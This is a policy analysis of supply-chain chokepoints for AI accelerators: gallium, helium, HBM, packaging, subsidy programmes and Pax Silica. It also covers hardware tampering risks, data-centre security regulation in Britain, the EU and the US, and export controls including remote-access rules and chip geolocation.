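| Gallium and germanium | Chinese refiners, with about 99% of primary gallium and 60% of germanium | China | 2 to 3 years at an existing refinery |
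| Advanced lithography | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands | 1 to 2 years per machine ordered, a decade or more for a rival |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan | 2 years in Taiwan, 3 to 5 in the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | 2 to 3 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, then ASE, Amkor and Intel | Taiwan | 1 to 3 years |
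| Rack assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, China, Mexico, United States | Months to a year |

The mineral shares come from a collection of essays published by the Oxford Semiconductor Conference (2026). Refiners get gallium as a byproduct of making alumina for aluminum, and much of their germanium from refining zinc, so nobody opens a mine for either metal. AI processors are made of silicon and use little of either. Gallium goes into efficient power converters and the lasers that send data between racks, and germanium goes into optical fiber. A ban would therefore disrupt supplies of the equipment around AI processors before supplies of the processors themselves.

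ASML ships only about 50 a year of its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, so ASML's output is limited by how fast Zeiss can polish them. Chip packaging similarly depends on the Japanese food company Ajinomoto, which makes nearly all of the insulating film used in the base layer beneath high-end processors.

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached high-volume production in late 2024. It has plenty of money to expand, with capital spending near the top of a $52 billion to $56 billion range, but CEPA reports that the company still describes its capacity as tight.

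The memory shares are based on revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix's share was 64 percent a year earlier. Buyers of HBM have alternative suppliers, unlike buyers of ASML's machines, but all three memory makers are running close to full capacity.

### Why the scarcest stage decides

Every accelerator needs processor dies, memory, packaging and a place in a rack. Monthly output therefore can't exceed the capacity of the scarcest stage:

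output = min(fabrication, memory, packaging, assembly)

Here is an invented industry, with each stage's capacity measured in accelerators per month:

| Stage | Today | Fabrication doubled | Memory raised by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Memory | 70,000 | 70,000 | 105,000 |
| Packaging | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Rack assembly | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
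| **Finished accelerators** | **70,000** | **70,000** | **90,000** |

Doubling fabrication capacity would cost tens of billions of dollars without increasing accelerator output, because dies for 130,000 accelerators would accumulate each month for lack of memory. Raising memory output by half would increase accelerator output, but only until packaging became the limit. A government that subsidizes fabrication because it is the best-known stage may therefore be paying for equipment that sits idle.

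CSIS estimated in 2025 that advanced chip production would have to grow by 72 to 96 percent a year until 2030 to meet its forecast of AI demand. Supply could grow that fast only if every stage of the supply chain expanded smoothly, and CSIS warned that even minor bottlenecks could spread, causing shortages and price spikes.

### Three months of stock, eighteen months of rebuilding

If a fire destroys the only plant that makes an essential part and rebuilding takes 18 months, buyers with a three-month stockpile can operate normally for three months and then have no parts for 15. If they ration the stock to half their normal use, it lasts six months, but they run at half speed throughout.

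A second source works differently, because it keeps producing. The table compares the two, assuming the second source can make half of what buyers need:

| Preparation | What buyers receive over 18 months | Total missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 18 months' supply |
| Three-month stockpile | Normal supply for 3 months, then nothing | 15 months' supply |
| Second source | Half of normal supply throughout | 9 months' supply |
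| Both | Normal supply for 6 months, then half | 6 months' supply |

A stockpile lasts twice as long if a second source covers half the shortfall. Stockpiles suit short interruptions, such as a closed port or a two-month export ban, and they also allow time to start slower remedies.

The cost of a stockpile depends on what is stored. The United States uses roughly 20 tonnes of gallium a year. Even at $2,000 a kilogram, a year's stock would cost $40 million, and the metal doesn't degrade in storage. Nvidia's data center sales came to about $51 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so three months' worth of finished accelerators would cost over a thousand times as much as the gallium and would be out of date within a few years. It therefore makes sense to stockpile near the start of the supply chain, where materials are cheap and don't become obsolete.

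The value of a second plant, whether domestic or in an allied country, depends on which risks it shares with the first. Another TSMC fab in Taiwan protects against a fire but not a blockade. A fab in Arizona helps in a blockade if its chips don't have to go back to Taiwan for packaging. Production in an allied country is usually quicker and cheaper to arrange than domestic production because the workers and suppliers are already there. But the buyer has to trust that the ally will keep exporting in a shortage, when its own companies want the same parts.

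### China's metals

China has repeatedly restricted exports of materials on which this supply chain depends. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for certain rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment. It greatly expanded those rules in October, calling for case-by-case review of exports meant for advanced processors and memory.

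Both measures are on hold as part of a trade truce. China paused the October rules for a year after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has extended the pause to January 10, 2027. The metals ban is suspended until January 27. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese researcher who calls the suspension a sign of goodwill, but it also reports that a ban on exports to American military users remains in force.

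Two-month extensions are too short for anyone to plan a refinery around. They let China maintain the threat without giving anything up, while the return of cheap Chinese metal makes it harder for competitors to raise money.

The Oxford Semiconductor Conference's essay on minerals, by Sethi, Allen and Lange, proposes that G7 governments offer grants, cheap loans and guaranteed purchases to particular plants, such as the alumina refinery in Gramercy, Louisiana. The metals are byproducts, so rich countries could recover a significant amount, relative to their demand, from the bauxite and zinc they already process. The metal would cost far more than China's, but each product uses so little that buyers would hardly notice. That makes this chokepoint one of the cheapest to remove.

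### Helium and the war with Iran

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during processing and to find leaks in vacuum equipment. Most of it comes from natural gas fields, and the three largest producers are the United States, Qatar and Russia. In 2026, Iran struck Qatari gas infrastructure and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which Qatar's exports pass through. This cut off about 30 percent of the world's helium supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

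Taiwan's chipmakers, the most important chokepoint in the chain, were the most exposed of the major buyers because their growing reliance on Qatar had created another chokepoint. They bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

Other producers then protected themselves by restricting helium exports. Russia did so in April, and China imposed a temporary ban on July 10. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing didn't expect the Gulf to reopen soon. By mid-July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

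Chipmakers seem to have coped so far. Memory makers shipped slightly more in the third quarter than before, which they couldn't have done if helium had run out. American supply probably explains much of this, and fabs can also recycle the gas.

Helium is hard to stockpile because liquid helium slowly boils away in its containers. An underground reservoir avoids this problem. The US government had one in Texas, but Congress ordered it privatized in 2013, and the government finished selling the system to the gas company Messer in 2024. On October 23, 2026, the Energy Department declared helium a critical material, which makes federal financing available to producers. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) quotes an assistant energy secretary who called helium a possible "single point of failure."

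### The memory shortage of 2026

Commercial demand, not an adversary, caused the year's biggest shortage, which was of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. HBM, the kind of DRAM used in AI accelerators, takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits. As cloud companies ordered more accelerators, memory makers moved capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that analysts expected the average price of SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM to rise 265 percent in 2026.

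In the third quarter, global DRAM revenue was almost five times what it had been a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped grew only about 4 percent. These figures are from Counterpoint Research, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Higher prices accounted for nearly all of the increase in revenue. At the average price of $1.90 per gigabit, the 16 gigabytes of DRAM in an ordinary laptop cost about $240.

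Demand also spread beyond accelerators because AI agents run a lot of ordinary software, which needs conventional processors and memory. Counterpoint found that AI data centers have gone from four GPUs per conventional processor to two, and it expects the ratio to approach one to one. As a result, revenue from ordinary server and PC memory grew much faster than revenue from HBM. DRAM wafers of every kind were scarce, so policies aimed only at HBM would have addressed only part of the shortage.

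SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 80 percent for the quarter, which gives it a strong reason to expand, but most of the industry's large new fabs won't produce anything until 2028. Buyers have responded by signing long-term agreements, and SK Hynix now has them with 14 major customers, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026). Such agreements cap the price of about half of all DRAM purchases, according to the market researcher TrendForce, as reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가* (박, 2026). They make supply more secure for a cloud company but don't add any memory, so a hospital buying a few servers has to compete for what is left.

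The supply of HBM became more resilient. SK Hynix had trouble with the signal timing of HBM4, the newest generation, and its customers were slow to approve it. Samsung, which had begun shipping HBM4 in February, picked up much of the business. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*). The estimate relies on regional export statistics, so it is uncertain which company sold more. Nvidia benefited from having a second supplier it had already tested. Samsung's previous generation had taken about a year and a half to pass Nvidia's tests, which is too long for a company that starts looking for a second supplier only after its first one fails.

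### What the subsidies have built

Governments have spent heavily to move chipmaking, mostly on fabrication.

| Program | Aim | Results |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act, $52.7 billion | About 20% of the world's most advanced processors by 2030 | TSMC has produced in volume in Arizona since late 2024. Intel's Ohio project has slipped from 2025 to 2030 or later. |
| EU Chips Act, €43 billion in public and private money | 20% of world chip production by 2030 | TSMC and partners are building a plant in Dresden. Intel canceled its larger one in Magdeburg. |
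| Japanese subsidies, several trillion yen | Revive domestic production, including the most advanced chips by 2027 | TSMC's Kumamoto plant opened on schedule. The state-backed company Rapidus made its first test transistors in 2025. |

The American program has done the most for AI. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer for a Blackwell accelerator made in Arizona. That wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and the memory came from Asia. Because the scarcest stage limits the whole supply, the Arizona production gave the United States no independent supply of accelerators. Amkor is building a packaging plant nearby that it expects to open in 2028.

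In the Atlantic Council brief *Supply chain*, Brackett (2026) asks Congress to extend its incentives to packaging and testing, and warns that early investments could otherwise be stranded. She also thinks officials have neglected FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after purchase. Defense systems, telecom networks and some AI services use FPGAs. Companies make them with older equipment, and China has built up enormous state-backed capacity in that kind of manufacturing.

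Europe will miss its target by a wide margin. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited the Commission's own forecast of 11.7 percent by 2030. Like the Kumamoto plant, the Dresden plant will make older kinds of chips for cars and factories. These are worth having after the car industry's shortages of 2021, but neither plant could make an accelerator. Europe's main strength in AI hardware is ASML, which predates the subsidies. Japan's is materials such as wafers and Ajinomoto's film. Japan is trying to add leading-edge fabrication through Rapidus, but going from test transistors to reliable mass production in two years would be very fast for a new company.

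### Pax Silica after a year

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate these efforts among allies. The *Pax Silica Declaration* refers to "reducing excessive dependencies and forging new connections with reliable partners," and covers everything from minerals to AI models. By August 2026 the group included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan.

Pax Silica has produced "few tangible outcomes to date," according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which supports the initiative. One outcome was a training program with Stanford University. The paper also mentions criticism that the commitments aren't binding and that Canada and Mexico are missing. Mexico's absence is odd for a supply-chain alliance, since many of America's AI servers come from there. There is also a dispute over whether a planned industrial hub in the Philippines would weaken Manila's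 jurisdiction. An American official tried to settle it in an interview with Seth (2026), published as *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*.

On November 15, ten governments signed another declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups. The signatories include South Korea, Japan and Qatar, so together they supply most of the world's HBM and much of its helium. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to the two tightest chokepoints in the chain, did not sign.

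Public funding for Pax Silica is small and uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, less than TSMC's capital spending over two days. In August it invited bids for a project worth up to $50 million to verify sensitive cargo in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that the government had spent anything from the fund or, as of mid-November, chosen a winner for the Panama project. The department hopes public money will attract much larger private sums, and it still could. A better test is whether any member has signed a long-term contract to buy, say, Korean gallium. Bean wanted to see such agreements by the first anniversary, this month.

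### The view from Beijing

China's leaders see their rivals controlling chokepoints in the same supply chain. American and Dutch export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best accelerators and ASML's advanced machines. In 2024 China responded by setting up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion, close to the size of the CHIPS Act. Chinese companies also stockpiled Samsung's HBM before American restrictions on it took effect that December.

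China's results are better than Europe's but still far short of independence. An American official said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. CEPA reports that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, raised its share of DRAM revenue from 4 percent to 10 percent in the year to mid-2026, helped by a shortage that made buyers less selective.

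The scarcest stage of production limits China's accelerator output too. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese fabs have to print each fine layer in several passes, which costs more and spoils more chips. Each Huawei accelerator also needs HBM, which CXMT has much less experience making than the Korean companies do, so China can multiply its supply of processor dies and still be short of accelerators. Beijing considers the higher cost worth paying because the alternative is to rely on a supplier that has already cut it off. American officials make the same argument about gallium.

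### Parts that arrive with something wrong

Buyers notice a missed shipment of parts at once, but tampering can go undetected for years. Using more suppliers adds more places where tampering could happen.

A component's firmware is the most useful thing for an attacker to tamper with. Someone at the factory could alter it, and so could a distributor, a repair shop or an intruder who has taken over the vendor's update server. Many brands often share one firmware supplier. In June 2025 CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in controller firmware that American Megatrends supplies to several large server makers. The flaw let an outsider take over the controller without a password. It was accidental, but a deliberate flaw in the same place would have reached as many machines.

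Counterfeiters usually want money. Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, sold tens of thousands of fake Cisco network devices that he bought from suppliers in China and Hong Kong. Many were old, cheaper models relabeled and loaded with pirated software. Some ended up in American military systems, and a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in 2024. Fakes like these mostly just fail, but if a swindler can get a fake device into a military network, a spy could too. Shortages help counterfeiters because desperate buyers turn to unofficial sellers.

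The batteries, power converters, pumps and cooling units in data centers also have controllers with their own firmware, and many can connect to the manufacturer for updates. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese power inverters and batteries. A hidden radio could let someone bypass a firewall and switch equipment off. It could also be an ordinary part that the maker failed to list, and nobody has published evidence that anyone has used one in an attack.

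In October 2026, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until the stores had to throw away food, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026).

### Rules on foreign-adversary technology

No single American law keeps suspect equipment out of private data centers. Several rules cover parts of the problem:

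| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department powers over foreign-adversary technology, from a 2019 executive order | Deals involving information and communications technology from countries such as China and Russia | Anything Commerce hasn't acted on |
| Section 889 of the 2019 defense act | Equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, for federal agencies and their contractors | Companies with no federal business |
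| Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act | Chips from SMIC, YMTC and CXMT in federal purchases, from December 2027 | Private purchases |
| Foreign investment reviews (CFIUS) | Foreign stakes in sensitive businesses, and land near military sites | Ordinary equipment purchases |
| Justice Department's Data Security Program | Access to Americans' sensitive data by people or companies tied to countries of concern | Equipment that could fail or be switched off |

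Commerce has the broadest power. It banned Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software in 2024, and in 2025 it issued a rule that phases out Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. It could write a similar rule for data center equipment, but Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had shelved planned restrictions of this kind ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi. Trade talks that protect gallium supplies can therefore delay rules meant to keep out tampered equipment.

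From December 2027, Section 5949 will require cloud companies that serve the government to prove that none of the relevant machines contain CXMT memory. If DRAM is still scarce then, this requirement will arrive just as CXMT becomes an important alternative supplier. Some companies will probably keep separate stocks for government work, and separate stocks use scarce memory less efficiently.

### Checking suppliers

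Where no ban applies, the main American guide is NIST's SP 800-161, which extends SP 800-53 to an organization's suppliers. Federal agencies follow it, and private companies may. A data center owner buying cooling controllers could apply it like this:

1. Decide how much damage the part could do. A controller that can shut down a whole hall deserves more attention than a light switch.
2. Investigate the supplier, including who owns it and where it gets its own parts and code.
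3. Write the requirements into the contract, such as a duty to report breaches and to pass the same terms on to subcontractors.
4. Inspect deliveries for signs of tampering or counterfeiting, and keep a record of where each part came from.
5. Repeat the checks when the supplier changes owners or moves production, and control how old parts leave the building.

WilmerHale similarly advises developers to find out where the equipment was designed, assembled, programmed, updated and serviced. A controller with a German label may run code written in one country and receive updates from another.

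These checks catch careless suppliers and crude fakes, but they are weaker against an intelligence agency, because a few altered lines in a million lines of firmware can look like an honest mistake. It is safer to assume that some parts are bad and to limit what they can do. The owner can block the controllers' internet access, install updates by hand after testing them, and keep manual switches for the pumps.

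The wider problem, according to Brackett, is that governments and companies haven't agreed on criteria for trusted AI infrastructure. Without shared criteria, each buyer sends suppliers its own questionnaire, and Pax Silica's members can't easily accept equipment that another member has approved.

### What it costs to make everything at home

The main objection is that making everything domestically would be extremely expensive. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that fully self-sufficient supply chains in each major region would require at least $1 trillion of investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. In another essay from the Oxford Semiconductor Conference, Dohmen and Bresnick conclude that most countries cannot achieve full independence in AI.

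Adding one extra source is much more affordable. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost between 5 and 20 percent more than those from Taiwan. If the processor dies in a $30,000 accelerator cost $1,000 to make, a 20 percent premium adds $200, less than 1 percent of the accelerator's price. Cost is therefore a weak objection to adding a fab for the most valuable chips, though it remains a strong objection to duplicating the whole chain.

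Domestic production can also be too concentrated in one place. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to Samsung's and NXP's fabs in Austin, Texas, and both needed about a month to recover. In 2024 Hurricane Helene stopped the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply most of the high-purity quartz used in making silicon wafers. Helium supply is now becoming more concentrated too. Asian chipmakers solved this year's supply problem by switching from Qatari to American helium, but Wang (2026) warns in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that this creates a new dependence. A hurricane, export ban or pipeline failure in the United States could now disrupt their helium supply as the closure of Hormuz did.

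Dohmen and Bresnick suggest that countries aim to reduce their dependence on any single foreign country for hardware, rather than try to own every stage of the supply chain. By that standard, the best place for a new plant is away from the existing ones. For HBM, most of which comes from South Korea, that could be Japan or the United States. For advanced packaging, it is Arizona, because the fabs there will depend on Taiwan until a nearby plant can package their chips.

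## Rules, purchasing conditions and export controls

A government that wants AI data centers and chips better protected has to change what private companies do. It can impose a legal duty on operators, attach security conditions to public money, land or contracts, or control who may buy the chips.

| | Legal duty | Condition | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Operators above a certain size | Companies that want the contract, land or permit | Exporters, and anyone who later resells or transfers the goods |
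| What triggers it | Running the service, or suffering an incident | Signing the agreement | A shipment, a resale or a change of use |
| What enforces it | Inspections and fines | Loss of the benefit, and fraud claims over false statements | Refused licenses, blacklisting and prosecution |
| Evidence that it works | Thin, because the newest duties are not yet in force | Weak where companies certify themselves | China has less computing, but smuggling and renting reduce the effect |

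Unlike rules and purchasing conditions, export controls are meant to keep computing power away from rivals. They don't make any data center harder to break into or disable.

### Britain: designated in 2024, still unregulated

Britain added data centers to its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside water, energy and the emergency services. Operators gained closer government support but no new obligations. In a policy paper on its planned law, the UK government acknowledges that data centers still have no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or resilience.

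The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would change that. It was in its final stages in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill covers data centers with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own business. A rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so the bill would cover a commercial site with eight or nine racks. It would cover a developer's private training cluster at about 83 racks, which is small for a frontier company.

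Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks, and the communications regulator Ofcom would supervise them. They would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. They would also have to tell customers likely to be harmed. The reporting duty would cover incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting service, so the theft of model weights could count. The maximum penalty would be £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Shelby (2026).

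Much of this depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write, which will define a "significant impact" and set the baseline security requirements, according to RPC's *Cyber_Bytes*. In *Regulating data centres*, Gowling WLG expects codes of practice and a period for operators to prepare, so the duties won't apply as soon as the bill becomes law.

Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, including foreign ones, and hold them to minimum standards, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. This might cover the maker of a data center's cooling controllers. In August the government suggested a ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). In October it proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, but Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says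 the details will again come later.

Britain's 2018 security rules for energy, water, transport and some other services give a rough idea of what to expect. A 2022 government review found that just over half of the operators had updated or strengthened their security policies since the rules began. That is a modest result, especially since policies are easier to change than defenses.

Singapore took a stricter approach in October 2026, when it passed a law that will require about two-thirds of its 70 data centers to have a license. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports fines of up to S$1 million or 10 percent of a company's turnover in Singapore. A license gives a regulator more leverage than a fine because an operator that loses its license has to close.

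### Europe's overlapping duties

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, already covers companies that sell cloud or data center services. They must manage risks from their suppliers, keep backups and plan for disaster recovery, and their senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. For the largest companies, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

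After a serious incident, operators must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. For data centers, a Commission regulation from October 2024 defines a serious incident as any of the following: a complete outage, limited service for more than an hour, physical entry by an intruder, or a suspected malicious breach of stored data. Theft of a customer's model weights would therefore have to be reported even if service continued normally.

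NIS2's data center rules apply to providers that sell data center services to others, so they exclude a company's in-house site. A developer that trained models in its own building and sold no cloud services could fall outside these rules, whereas Britain would cover the same building if it exceeded ten megawatts.

The critical entities directive, a companion law on physical resilience, does little to fill the gap. Member states had until July 2026 to identify their critical entities, which must prepare for hazards such as floods and sabotage. But the directive exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties, because NIS2 already requires protection against physical hazards. For a data center, the main effect of being identified as critical is that NIS2's stricter supervision applies regardless of its size.

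The AI Act regulates the model's developer instead of the building's owner. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice explains what the Commission expects. Signatories set a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing, which corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3. They also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, within five days. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, but "adequate" is open to interpretation, and the code does not clearly require developers to stop an attack by a top-tier intelligence agency.

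The European system is hard to evaluate because countries adopted it late. Member states had until October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law. In May 2025 the Commission warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal where companies could meet several reporting duties at once. In January 2026 it proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years and to set a common policy for the cloud services that public bodies buy. More capacity would help with outages, but building it quickly could mean buying from the suppliers that the revised Cybersecurity Act is meant to keep out.

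### The American reporting rule

The nearest American equivalent is the incident reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022. It would require covered infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final version reached the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

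Once it takes effect, the rule will require companies to report incidents but not to prevent them. CISA's enforcement process is also slower than a European fine. If CISA suspects a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the case to the Justice Department, which can go to court.

Companies object more to duplicate reporting than to the reporting requirement itself. One cyberattack on a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Many commenters on CISA's draft asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other rules. These requests are reasonable, since engineers who are filing several reports have less time to remove the intruder. But a narrower rule could miss AI companies. The 2024 draft based coverage largely on company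 size and membership in an existing sector, and CISA did not write it with model developers in mind.

### Security as the price of a contract

American AI policy relies more on conditions in contracts and permits than on legal duties. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for standards for high-security data centers and for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the power and telecommunications systems that AI depends on. It also recommended exploring ways to verify where exported chips are. The National Cyber Strategy of March 2026 named data centers among the infrastructure to protect and promised lighter regulation. Both documents tell agencies what to put into contracts, permits and rules, but neither binds companies.

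In Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering companies that develop, deploy, store or host it. The framework must address insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and set stricter requirements for more sensitive systems. Congress wanted it to build on the Pentagon's existing certification program for contractors. The requirements bind a company only when they appear in a contract it signs.

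The Pentagon created the certification program because relying on contractors' promises that they had followed NIST's rules worked badly. In 2019, the department's inspector general found that some contractors lacked basic protections such as multifactor login. The Pentagon is now phasing in outside assessments for sensitive work. A false promise can also lead to legal claims. In 2025, the defense company Raytheon and a business that had bought part of it agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements. The company did not admit liability.

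The more a contract is worth, the more security the government can require in return. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each. A month's delay costs the owner of a $30 billion cluster about $500 million, so a developer considering only money would give up a $200 million contract rather than accept a two-week delay. A contract of that size can pay for careful handling of the government's copy of a model, but hardly for securing the whole company.

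### Land and permits

Offering faster permits in exchange for security measures could achieve more. If a $30 billion cluster's accelerators were already on order, opening six months sooner would be worth up to $3 billion to the owner, enough to pay for thick walls and a vetting program. The Institute for Progress proposed this kind of trade in 2025.

The United States had such a policy for about six months. President Biden's executive order of January 2025 offered federal land for frontier data centers to developers that agreed to security standards for their facilities and model weights. President Trump revoked it in July and replaced it with an order that speeds up permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, without requiring any particular level of protection in return. No one had time to build a site under Biden's order, so there is no evidence of whether developers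 would have met the standards.

Permit conditions have a practical weakness, because an agency has the most leverage before construction, when there is nothing to inspect. Once a developer has spent billions of dollars and the local grid has been rebuilt around the site, officials are unlikely to close it over a missing encryption device. A better design would grant the benefits in stages, for example by allowing the second half of a site's power connection only after an outside team has tested the first half.

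### Buying chips and renting them

Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses for exporting its most advanced accelerators to China, and it has changed the rules many times. It now decides case by case whether to allow exports to China of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. The main gap in the rules was that a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a Malaysian data center without importing them.

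*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center that will provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a data center in Norway would need a license to serve a Chinese developer on that scale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the rule much more narrowly, as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

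"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 and a Blackwell B200 about 36,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, fewer than five full racks. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips with roughly the H100's rating. At 40 percent efficiency, training on 760 H100s would take more than a year to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model is among the most capable.

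A tenant could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips at each of ten sites, but the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance work as a single system, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Ten unconnected sites would be poorly suited to training one large model, but they could answer users' requests or generate practice data for reinforcement learning.

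The duty also continues after the sale. An owner who bought chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer needs a license for the change. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Enforcement therefore depends on each operator knowing who ultimately owns its tenants, and a hasty check can miss this if the tenant is a shell company with a Singaporean director. WilmerHale advises operators to check the identity and intended use of every tenant and cloud customer.

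The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies routinely use to choose the products or videos that users see. But these systems run on the same accelerators as language models, and an operator can't easily tell which one a customer is running. A customer with 5,000 accelerators for video recommendations could switch some of them overnight to training a chatbot.

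The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department considers diversion likely. American companies building there are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.

Congress is considering three bills on chip exports to China that would go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed in early December to add them to the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text includes all three bills and that both chambers still have to vote on it.

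| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to adopt them |

### Locating a chip by its reply time

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported accelerators. The mechanism could be an inspection, a statement by the owner or a signal from the chip. A signal from the chip is the most demanding of the three options and the hardest to cheat.

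A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its built-in key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer without stealing its key. A busy network also adds delay, so the server repeats the test and uses the fastest reply.

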